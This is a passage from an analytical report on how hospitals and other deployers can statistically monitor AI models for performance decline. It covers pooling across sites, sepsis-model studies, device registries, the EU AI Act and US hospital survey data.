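2.8 × √((0.900 × 0.100 + 0.886 × 0.114)/8,000) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. One hospital alone can detect only a fall of 6.7 points.

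Together, the 20 hospitals have 640 patients with the outcome each year. By pooling their data, they can detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to about 73%. A single hospital comparing two years would probably miss a fall from 80% unless sensitivity dropped below 50%.

Pooling also speeds up detection when a vendor's update reaches every hospital at once. Suppose the hospitals share one CUSUM chart that averages one false alarm every five years. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the standard formulas give a detection delay of about 420 patients. At 8,000 patients a year across all the hospitals, that is 19 days, compared with six months for a hospital with its own chart. For a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the delay is about ten weeks instead of 1.2 years. These delays don't include any wait for labels.

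Gaps between groups are still hard to detect. The 20 hospitals have about 520 majority patients and 120 minority patients with the outcome. If the model catches 80% of the majority patients, the smallest sensitivity gap they can reliably find in a year is

2.8 × √(0.80 × 0.20/520 + 0.67 × 0.33/120) = 0.13,

or 13 points. That is far better than the 60 points for one hospital, but a model that caught 80% of majority patients and 70% of minority patients would often pass. Detecting a five-point gap would take well over 100 hospitals.

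### When the change differs between hospitals

These figures assume that the model gets worse by the same amount everywhere. In practice an update might cost one hospital six points and another none. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true changes between hospitals, and σ for the standard error of the change that one hospital measures. The variances add, so with k hospitals of equal size the standard error of the average change is

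SE = √((τ² + σ²)/k).

With 400 patients in each period, σ is about 2.2 points. If τ is 3 points, the standard error for 20 hospitals is √((9 + 4.9)/20), or 0.83 points, and the smallest average fall they can detect is 2.3 points. The true figure is nearer 2.5 points because the hospitals estimate τ from only 20 results.

More patients per hospital would reduce σ but not τ. The table shows the smallest detectable average fall for different combinations.

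| Hospitals | Patients per hospital in each period | Same change everywhere | Changes vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 400 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 800 | 1.0 point | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 400 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |
| 20 | unlimited | any fall | 1.9 points |

If 20 hospitals each contribute 400 patients, the total can be doubled by adding 20 more hospitals of the same size or 400 more patients at each of the first 20. Both have the same effect if the change is the same at every hospital, but adding hospitals helps much more if the change varies between them.

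The right column depends on the question. If the 20 hospitals only want to know whether the model has got worse on average across their own sites, 1.4 points is about right even when the change varies from hospital to hospital, because they have measured every hospital they care about. The larger figure applies if they want to draw a conclusion about all the hospitals that use the model, because the 20 are then only a sample.

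A fixed-effect analysis assumes that the true change is the same at every hospital and weights each result by 1/σ², so large hospitals dominate. A random-effects analysis allows the true changes to differ and uses weights of 1/(σ² + τ²). Suppose one hospital has 10,000 patients in each period and another has 400. The larger hospital gets 25 times the weight of the smaller one in a fixed-effect analysis, but only about 1.5 times the weight in a random-effects analysis with τ at 3 points, because even a very precise result describes only one hospital.

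### One failing hospital in a good average

Neither kind of average measures how the model is doing on a particular hospital's patients. If τ is 3 points and the average change is close to zero, a hospital that relies on the average will typically be wrong about its own change by 3 points, and one that relies on its own two years of data will typically be wrong by 2.1 points. A partially pooled estimate, which lies between the average and the hospital's own result, is typically wrong by 1.7 points. The hospital's own result would be that precise with 600 patients a year instead of 400. Auditors use the same shrinkage method for small groups.

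Both pooling and shrinkage can hide a local failure. Suppose accuracy stays at 90% at 19 hospitals but falls to 80% at the twentieth, which has changed its laboratory equipment. Average accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, and the pooled test has less than a 20% chance of detecting that in a given year. But the twentieth hospital's errors double from 40 to 80 a year, and its own year-on-year test has about a 98% chance of detecting the increase.

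Partial pooling reports the failure but understates it. If the hospital measures a fall of exactly 10 points, the standard error is 2.5 points. With τ at 3 points, the weight on its own result is 9/(9 + 6.25), or 0.59, and the estimate is

0.5 + 0.59 × (10 − 0.5) = 6.1 points.

If the analyst had assumed that τ was only 1 point, based on years when sites varied less, the weight would be 0.14 and the estimate would be 1.8 points, which staff might well ignore.

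Whoever runs the pool should therefore test each hospital's result as well as the average. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the chance of catching the 10-point fall is about 83%. The chance of catching a 5-point fall at one hospital is about 19%, which is lower than if that hospital ran a single uncorrected test itself. Pooling is good at detecting failures that hospitals share, such as a bad update, but it does little for a hospital with a moderate problem that no other hospital has.

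### How much results differ between sites

Studies of Epic's first sepsis model suggest that the differences can be large. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all patients.

Patrick Lyons and colleagues then compared the model's performance at nine US hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports AUROCs for these hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The review's random-effects pooled average is 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, and five of the nine hospitals fall outside that interval. Because the interval describes the average, a new hospital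 should expect a much wider range, from about 0.50 to 0.80 judging by the spread of the review's 11 results.

The review also reports an I² of 99.7%, which estimates the share of the variation between results that chance cannot explain. It is so high partly because each study was very large and had little sampling error. For 20 hospitals with 400 patients in each period and a τ of 3 points, I² would be about two-thirds.

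Lyons and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, compared with 4% to 8% at the other seven. One explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients. A hospital can use such findings to compare itself with similar hospitals instead of with the overall average.

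A small hospital can detect differences this large on its own. If the model's true AUROC at the 400-patient hospital were 0.54, a one-sided test against a target of 0.72 would detect the shortfall about 95% of the time.

The second version's performance also varies between sites. Wong and colleagues found the lowest AUROCs, 0.82 and 0.85, at specialist referral centres, and the highest, 0.90 and 0.92, at systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. All four had first tuned the model to their own records, so the study did not measure how it performs untuned. Untuned performance matters to small hospitals because Epic recommends tuning the model on at least 35,000 encounters, and the hospital in the running example would need almost 90 years to collect that many.

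Data pooled across sites can still be sparse. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed a model that looks for COVID-19 on chest X-rays at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. Its AUROC was 0.70 in live use, compared with 0.80 on earlier X-rays from the same hospital system, 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory University. On public collections of X-rays it had exceeded 0.95, which the researchers call unrealistic.

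The researchers calculated that they needed 3,980 predictions for 80% power if 5% of patients had COVID-19, and collected 5,335, of which 258 came from patients with the disease. In describing the calculation, they did not state the size of the difference they wanted to detect. To look for drift, they divided the X-rays into four successive periods. The AUROC was 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and they concluded that there was no significant drift. But the intervals were 0.12 to 0.18 wide, so a comparison of the first and last periods could reliably detect only a change of about 0.15 or more. Each hospital contributed an average of about 445 X-rays and 22 patients with COVID-19, fewer outcomes than the running example has in a year.

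Calibration can vary between sites even more than ranking does. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* (Tracy, Fazla and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple score that predicts death in hospital from seven facts about an intensive-care patient. The main analysis covered 447,350 admissions in seven national or regional registries. The pooled AUROC was 0.76, and six of the seven registries exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.70 for acceptable performance. But actual deaths ranged from 42% of the predicted number in Australia and New Zealand to 113% in India.

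Dividing total deaths by total predicted deaths across all the registries would give a ratio of about 0.6, mainly because Australia and New Zealand supplied so many patients. An Indian hospital that multiplied its predictions by this ratio would cut them by about 40%, although they were already too low. The smallest registry, in Nepal, had 621 admissions and 75 deaths. Its ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.12, so the registry could not have detected a moderate error in the predicted risks from its own data.

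### Registries that watch for failures

Hospitals have pooled results for years to monitor medical devices. Many US hospitals report their heart procedures to the CathPCI Registry, a shared database that records the same details for every patient. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues used it in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017) to study Mynx, a device that seals the artery after a procedure through the groin. They matched 73,124 Mynx patients with similar patients who received other devices. Blood vessel complications occurred in 1.2% of Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others. The first alerts came within 12 months, and a later sample of 48,992 patients confirmed them.

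No hospital could have found this alone, because detecting a difference between 1.2% and 0.8% takes nearly 10,000 patients in each group. *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification in the CathPCI DELTA study*, a follow-up by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues with a longer record, reports that 1,479 centres used Mynx in 109,857 patients over four and a quarter years. At about 17 patients per centre per year, an average centre would have needed more than 500 years to treat enough patients with Mynx.

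The system repeated the comparison every three months, with O'Brien–Fleming limits to control false alarms. In the original study, it raised its main alert after nine months. Majithia and colleagues added earlier records and showed that the same system could have raised the alert 12 months sooner if monitoring had begun in 2009. Surgeons and cardiologists used nearly 25,000 more of the devices in those 12 months. For the same reason, a deployer of an AI model benefits from starting to collect comparable results when the model arrives instead of when someone becomes suspicious.

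A pooled alert may also reflect a problem at one site. Kumar, Matheny and colleagues (2015), in *The data extraction and longitudinal trend analysis network study*, monitored 23,805 procedures at five Massachusetts hospitals. Two of their 24 analyses raised alerts, both for a closure device called Perclose. Patients who received it had about twice the usual risk of any blood vessel complication, but the excess came mainly from one hospital. From the pooled figure alone, the analysts might have blamed the device for an effect of that hospital's patients or technique.

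The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry for radiology AI, in November 2024. It was set up to collect the outputs of imaging models, details of the patient and the scan, and information from the radiologist's report. A site can follow its own results over time and compare them with national benchmarks from sites that use identical or similar products. This requires little extra labelling because radiologists already write the reports. But a radiologist who has seen the model's output may repeat its mistakes, so agreement between the two can overstate the model's accuracy.

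The college has since published the registry's technical framework. In December 2026 it also announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme covers governance, deployment and monitoring, and will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

A broader US effort has only begun. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build this method. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker named no hospitals, timetable or contract value.

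ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports. These can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but not how often it happens, because hospitals report only the problems they notice and not the number of patients for whom the model worked. Majithia and colleagues make the same criticism of voluntary reports about other devices.

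### Obstacles to combining results

Hospitals first have to agree on what counts as the outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second Epic model on 198,494 encounters in one nine-hospital system, using three standard definitions of sepsis. The patients and the scores were the same each time:

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
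|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The definition of sepsis alone changed the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four health systems, which all used Sepsis-3. If hospitals in a pool used different definitions, an analyst could easily mistake the effect of the definitions for a difference in the model's performance. A hospital that switched definitions between two years could likewise report a fall in performance that never happened.

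Sites that pool results also have to agree on how to score the model. Epic's model updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so it can be scored once per hospital stay or on every prediction. Wong and colleagues did both. At Emory Healthcare, the AUROC was 0.90 by stay and 0.76 by prediction, and Emory's rank among the four health systems fell from second to third.

Differences in model versions and alert thresholds also make pooling harder. Hospitals run two versions of Epic's model, and sites that tune the second version have slightly different models under one name. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100. If a pool compared sensitivity at one fixed threshold, Michigan's model would look much less sensitive than Emory's, even if each hospital had chosen a threshold that suited it. Comparing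 AUROCs avoids this problem but does not show how many patients the hospitals' actual alerts miss. Each record in a pool should therefore include the model version, any local tuning and the threshold in use.

Privacy is easier to manage, because hospitals can pool results without sharing patient records. Tracy and colleagues used federated evaluation: they sent each registry a data dictionary and analysis scripts, and the registries ran the scripts on their own computers and returned only summary results. Wong and colleagues also shared no patient data between sites, and FAMOS used a similar arrangement for X-ray tools. To pool accuracy and sensitivity, each hospital needs to send only four counts for each group of patients: flagged patients with the outcome, flagged patients without it, unflagged patients with it, and unflagged patients without it.

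Small counts can still identify people, and some privacy rules forbid organisations to release them. If the 20 hospitals had to withhold every count below ten, the pool would have no data on their minority patients with the outcome, the group for which data were most needed. The hospitals could avoid this by having a trusted organisation add up the counts and release only the totals, or by using encryption that reveals only the sum.

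Contracts may limit what a deployer can tell others about a vendor's product, and basic information is sometimes hard to obtain. Epic keeps its performance summaries on a website that requires institutional access. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's results on the second version. A hospital that wants to join a pool needs the right to share its test results and to learn which version it is running. It has the most bargaining power to request both before it signs the contract.

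Each hospital also has little financial reason to take part. Adding a twenty-first hospital to the pool reduces the smallest detectable uniform fall only from 1.37 points to 1.34. The new hospital pays for its own labels and staff time, while the others share the benefit. Even with the scripts already written, only 12 of the 40 registries that Tracy and colleagues approached completed the analysis, and five of those did not systematically record deaths after patients left intensive care.

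Outside funding can solve this, though the funder may influence what the pool measures. The FDA paid for much of the work on Mynx and is now paying ECRI. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that twelve US health systems formed a consortium in August 2026 with Aidoc, a company that sells diagnostic AI, to share evidence and lessons about governance. A vendor is well placed to organise a pool because it already deals with every customer, but it has a commercial interest in the results.

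## What rules ask of deployers and what deployers do

A rule that makes deployers monitor an AI model could specify how many cases to check, how large a failure the check should be able to find, or how often the check may be wrong. Without such numbers, a deployer can comply by running a check that has little chance of finding a failure. Neither Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out deployers' duties, nor the main US guidance on monitoring AI in hospitals contains any of these numbers.

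### The EU's AI Act

Article 26 applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed it, and deployers must now comply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and marking pupils' work, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). A hospital with a sepsis model may therefore have eight months longer to comply than a school with an essay marker.

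The European Commission's *Article 26* page, in paragraph 5, requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must stop using it and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

The vendor's instructions could supply the missing numbers, but paragraph 5 allows a vendor to tell hospitals to check 50 patients a year or 1,000. Checking 50 patients can reliably detect a fall in accuracy of about 12 percentage points from a fixed target of 90%, while checking 1,000 can detect a fall of 2.4 points. Vendors have some reason to prefer the smaller check, which costs their customers less and is less likely to reveal a fault in the product.

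Article 26 also sets no threshold for how much evidence gives a deployer "reason to consider" that there is a risk. Suppose the model in the running example misses 10 of the year's 32 patients with the outcome, instead of the usual six. If its sensitivity were still 80%, it would miss 10 or more in about 9% of years. If its sensitivity had fallen to 70%, that would happen in about half of years. A hospital that suspended the model after such a year would sometimes lose the benefit of a model that was working normally, while one that waited for stronger evidence might go on using a failing model.

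Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. They need no statistics for this, because a single case is enough. But the hospital's model misses about six patients a year even when its performance has not declined, so one death after a missed alert is weak evidence that the model has got worse.

Two other duties affect what a deployer can find out. Deployers who control a system's input data must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Simple counts of patients' ages or missing test results would help with this. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. In six months the hospital sees about 200 patients, of whom 16 have the outcome. If the hospital deleted older logs and had not stored the model's scores elsewhere, it could not compare one year with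 the next.

Paragraph 5 also requires deployers to inform vendors "where relevant" under Article 72, which covers the vendor's own monitoring after a sale. A vendor could calculate an error rate by pooling full results from many hospitals, but not from reports of suspected failures alone.

### Colorado's repealed impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further by requiring deployers to carry out impact assessments, run risk-management programmes and use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the act was due to take effect on 30 June. Deployers therefore never had to complete an assessment under the 2024 act.

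The replacement, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or college admission. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), another law firm's analysis, a deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool and, if the decision goes against them, explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

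None of these duties involves measuring how well the tool works, so SB 189 contains no performance check that would need a sample size. It also largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and excludes FDA-regulated medical devices from most requirements. It would therefore change little for the hospital in the running example. When the firm published its analysis, a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still have delayed the law's start date.

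The new law may nonetheless help schools and employers detect failures. Vendors must give deployers instructions for monitoring the tool and tell them within a reasonable time about updates that may affect its performance. A school that learns of an update can run the new version on essays the old one has already marked.

Human reviews also produce some evidence, because a reviewer gives a second opinion on some rejected applicants. But the applicants who ask for a review are not a random sample, so if reviewers overturn 10 of 20 decisions, the employer knows that the tool can be wrong but not how often it is wrong about the other rejected applicants.

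### Guidance for US hospitals

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and patient organisations, published joint guidance. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to validate and test their tools regularly and to match the monitoring to the risk. Tools that drive clinical decisions should be checked "more often", while periodic checks are enough for administrative tools. The monitoring section does not define "more often" or state how many cases a check needs or what it should be able to detect.

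The guidance is more specific about what to ask vendors. It says that before buying, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate or tune the tool on a sample representative of the hospital's setting. The two organisations also recommend clear channels for vendors to announce updates, so that hospitals can run an unplanned check. The guidance calls for tests on local data and regular audits to address bias, according to the summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). A small hospital can easily ask a vendor for its results by group, but its own audit would detect only very large gaps between groups.

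Both organisations have since built on the guidance. On 27 May 2026 CHAI (2026) released playbooks with baseline controls, examples and tools for putting such advice into practice. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres, contributed, and each hospital is meant to adapt the controls to its own circumstances. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. According to the trade magazine 24x7, its standards cover areas including monitoring and validation, but it certifies the organisation's processes, not the AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still use a model that works badly on its patients if its checks covered too few cases to reveal the problem.

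Radiologists have gone furthest towards a fixed timetable. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) wrote *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* on behalf of five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. One of its key statements calls for re-evaluating the performance of all AI models in clinical use at least once a year. Elsewhere, the paper recommends only that departments consider each year whether they need to assess performance.

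For periodic checks, Brady and colleagues recommend a new set of "an appropriate number of clinical cases" but do not say how to calculate that number. The hospital in the running example could follow this advice with one year's 400 patients and still probably miss a three-point fall in accuracy from the year before. Brady and colleagues would like every site to run a statistically rigorous test on its own data before adopting a tool, but accept that this may not be feasible. At a minimum, they say, a site should compare its patients and equipment with those in the vendor's tests. This comparison needs no labels, and it can show that a hospital is about to use a tool on children when the vendor tested it only on adults.

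They also describe a five-step local evaluation for departments deciding whether to adopt a tool. It includes a search for "WOW cases", in which the model finds something that impresses the radiologists. To make the final decision, the department weighs the number and value of these cases against the share of the model's alerts that are correct. Such cases may persuade staff to use a tool, but they are chosen because the model did well, so they cannot show how many patients it misses.

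The FDA's requirements fall mainly on manufacturers. In January 2024, Brady and colleagues knew of no specific requirement for manufacturers to monitor how their AI products perform over time, although the FDA's planned approach included real-world monitoring throughout a product's life. According to ECRI's head, the agency has since engaged ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

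### What hospitals report

The best figures on what deployers do come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. Of these hospitals, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. Most of the rest did not know whether they had. That leaves about 3% to 5%, depending on the type of check, that had evaluated none.

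Fewer hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% after implementation. The accuracy and bias figures had risen from 63% and 44% in 2023, and the survey had not previously asked about evaluation after implementation. The table breaks the 2024 figures down by type of hospital. Chang and colleagues do not state whether the breakdown counts hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, but its figures average to the overall shares above.

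| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Evaluation rates differ far more by system membership than by hospital size. Large hospitals were nine percentage points more likely than small ones to have evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, while system members were 35 points more likely than independent hospitals. Systems may share data scientists and test results, which would spread the cost of an evaluation over many sites. But system members also differ from independent hospitals in other ways, such as which records software they use, so the comparison does not prove that sharing explains the gap.

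The question's wording may explain some of the gap, because it covers evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system". If a health system tests a model once on pooled data from 20 hospitals, all 20 can answer that they have evaluated it, even if the test could not have revealed a failure at one site.

Other analyses of the 2024 survey found similar results. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) counted how many of the three checks each hospital had applied to most or all of its models. Among 1,752 hospitals with predictive models, 47% had done all three and 33% had done none. Its sample was slightly broader than Chang and colleagues' because it included hospitals whose models ran outside the records system.

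Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found almost the same shares as Chang and colleagues and called evaluation "still limited". They also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. A hospital that does not know who built its model cannot ask the developer for test results or follow the developer's monitoring instructions.

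These figures may be too favourable. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. All three analyses give extra weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond, but this cannot fully correct for differences between hospitals of the same kind. For example, an independent hospital with a good monitoring programme may be more willing to answer than one without.

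The answers also depend on what a survey counts as an evaluation. Brady and colleagues cite a radiology AI survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their tools' diagnostic accuracy. A hospital that tested a tool once, before installing it, could count as having evaluated its accuracy in one survey and as not assessing it regularly in the other.

### What a reported evaluation could have found

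In its survey, the hospital association asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated, with answers from "all" to "none". It did not ask how many patients the hospital had tested a model on, how many of them had the outcome, or how large a failure the test could have detected. A hospital that tested its model on 50 patients would give the same answer as one that used 5,000, although the first could reliably detect only a fall in accuracy of 12 points or more and the second could detect a fall of about one point.

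The figures for bias are even harder to interpret. The survey's example of a bias check compares how often a model wrongly flags patients of different races. In the running example, about 74 minority patients and 294 majority patients do not have the outcome, and the model wrongly flags about 9% of them. With these numbers, the hospital could reliably detect a gap only if the model wrongly flagged about 24% of the minority patients. If the model wrongly flagged minority patients twice as often as others, the check could miss it, and the hospital could still truthfully report that it had evaluated the model for bias.

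A hospital could also report that it had evaluated every model even if it had never acted on the results. In the survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models. The survey had no question about what result would lead them to switch a model off.

### More tools, and fewer labels

Hospitals now have many more AI tools to check. In the association's 2025 survey, 81% of hospitals reported using some form of AI, with 77% using generative AI and 69% using predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The share using generative AI built into their electronic records system roughly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

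Hospitals that reported using AI had an average of nine of the 16 uses on the survey's list. A hospital that checked nine tools once a year, on 400 labelled cases each, would need 3,600 labels a year.

Many of the new tools do not produce outcomes that a hospital can count, so someone has to read their output to check it. The most common tool was software that writes notes from recordings of patients' appointments, which 73% of hospitals used, and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries.

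Smaller hospitals are adopting these tools too. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but found no statistically significant difference for generative AI. They also found that hospitals in a health system were 24 points more likely than others to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI.

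Hospitals may not have learned to evaluate AI before they adopted generative tools. In 2024 data, Everson and colleagues found that 40% of the hospitals that had done all three checks on their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that had done only one. The hospitals that had done all three were more likely to be planning to adopt it within a year. Richwine and colleagues did not report how many hospitals evaluated their generative tools in 2025.

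### Schools and employers

The hospital surveys don't cover schools or employers, although the EU's Act and Colorado's new law apply to both. The nearest evidence for employers is the search that found New York City bias audits at 18 of 391 firms. But an employer may test a tool without publishing anything, and the audits measure selection rates, not accuracy.

The review of ten curriculum and software vendors covers the vendors' evidence, not how many schools test the products themselves. Researchers could survey schools on how many pieces of work a teacher had marked independently to check the AI's marks, and how many came from each group of pupils. From those counts, anyone could work out the smallest error the school would probably have found.

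## How far governance can rely on deployers' checks

The case for relying on deployers to find failures in AI models has four steps:

1. A model's performance depends on local conditions.
2. Deployers can see those conditions.
3. Their checks would therefore reveal an important failure.
4. So a clean check, meaning one that finds no problem, is good evidence that the model is safe to keep using.

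Strong evidence shows that model performance varies between sites, and deployers know things about their own conditions that vendors do not. But a check on a few hundred cases often misses important failures, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than regulators would need to rely on such checks.

### The case for recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue for local checks on principle. They say that passing a test on one or a few outside data sets, often chosen because they were available, doesn't prove that a clinical model will work elsewhere, although researchers usually treat it as proof. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as how ill its patients are. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts readmission could work equally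 well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ.

They propose that every site test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. A hospital would first test the model on its historical records, then run it without showing staff its output and tune it on the results. They argue that only a local test can account for how a hospital's staff respond to the model, which determines whether it is useful.

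There is also a statistical reason to favour local data. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of three percentage points. An estimate of one hospital's accuracy then has a standard error of three points whether it comes from 100 local patients or from unlimited data from elsewhere.

The proposal is weaker on what small sites can learn. Youssef and colleagues give no sample sizes, yet they expect local validation to assess fairness robustly. A hospital with six outcomes a year among minority patients cannot do that. They take the idea from machine learning operations, the discipline of running and updating models on a larger scale than that of a hospital with 400 patients a year.

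Tuning also leaves less data for testing. If the hospital tunes the model on 200 of its 400 patients, it has only 200 left for a fair test, and the smallest drop it can detect below a fixed 90% target grows from four percentage points to almost six. Each round of tuning also produces a new model, so the hospital has to measure a new baseline.

### What deployers can see

A hospital knows whether it uses a sepsis alert in the emergency department or on the wards, and what else its nurses have to do, but the vendor may know neither. Such facts can change how well an alert works, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*.

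Deployers cannot see some things that matter, such as how rejected applicants would have done in the job or whether the vendor has changed the model.

Many deployers also lack the staff and money for regular tests. Interviewees quoted in Health Education England's *Local validation* saw a risk in blindly accepting validations from other settings, but doubted that every NHS site could sustain its own. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reports that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said hospitals need to validate AI where they use it. Angus and colleagues also quote him as saying that no US health system could do this.

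Califf's claim is too strong, because Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. But the hospital in the running example would need 42 years to see as many outcomes as the University of Michigan alone contributed to that study.

Even an accurate model may not help patients, and a small deployer has little chance of finding out whether it does. Angus and colleagues point out that the monitoring standards proposed so far cover safety and compliance, but not whether patients do better. Suppose acting on the model's alerts reduces the share of patients with the outcome from 8% to 6%. Comparing a year with the model to a year without it would give the hospital about a 20% chance of detecting this benefit. For an 80% chance, it would need about 2,550 patients in each period, or more than 12 years of data in total.

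### What a clean result proves

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospitals like the one in the running example, the model has degraded at 200. Each hospital compares this year's accuracy with last year's, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85% at those 200 hospitals, the test has 57% power, so it detects 114 of the failures and misses 86. Of the 800 hospitals where nothing has changed, 760 get a clean result. The model has therefore degraded at 86 of the 846 hospitals with clean results, or about 10%.

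Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any check. Write d for the chance of degradation before the check and f for the false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance of degradation is

d(1 − power) / [d(1 − power) + (1 − d)(1 − f)].

A sensitivity comparison that finds no decline is much weaker evidence. With 32 outcomes in each year, the test has only 15% power to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. It misses 170 of the 200 failures, so 170 of the 930 clean results are wrong. After a year of collecting labels, a clean result lowers the hospital's estimate of the chance of degradation only from 20% to about 18%.

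The 20% is an assumption, because nobody has good figures on how often models degrade. The table shows how the results change with other values.

| Chance of degradation before the check | After a clean comparison of accuracy | After a clean comparison of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 47% |

A clean result lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 5% if the check has 80% power, and to 1% if it has about 96% power. The result applies only to the period it covers, so if the vendor updates the model the next day, the hospital faces whatever chance of failure the new version carries.

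Alarms are much better evidence than clean results. A significant fall in accuracy raises the chance that the model has degraded from 20% to about 85%, and even a significant fall in sensitivity raises it to about 60%. A regulator therefore has good reason to act on a deployer's alarm, but much less reason to assume that a model has not degraded when a deployer raises no alarm.

### When a small check is enough

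Large failures show up in small samples. If the model's accuracy fell by ten points, to 80%, the year-on-year comparison would detect the fall about 98% of the time. Finding no fall would therefore lower the estimated chance of such a failure from 20% to less than 1%.

This holds only if the deployer measures the right thing. If the model missed all 32 patients with the outcome and otherwise worked as before, the comparison of accuracy would fail to detect the problem about one time in five, whereas counting the missed patients would reveal it immediately.

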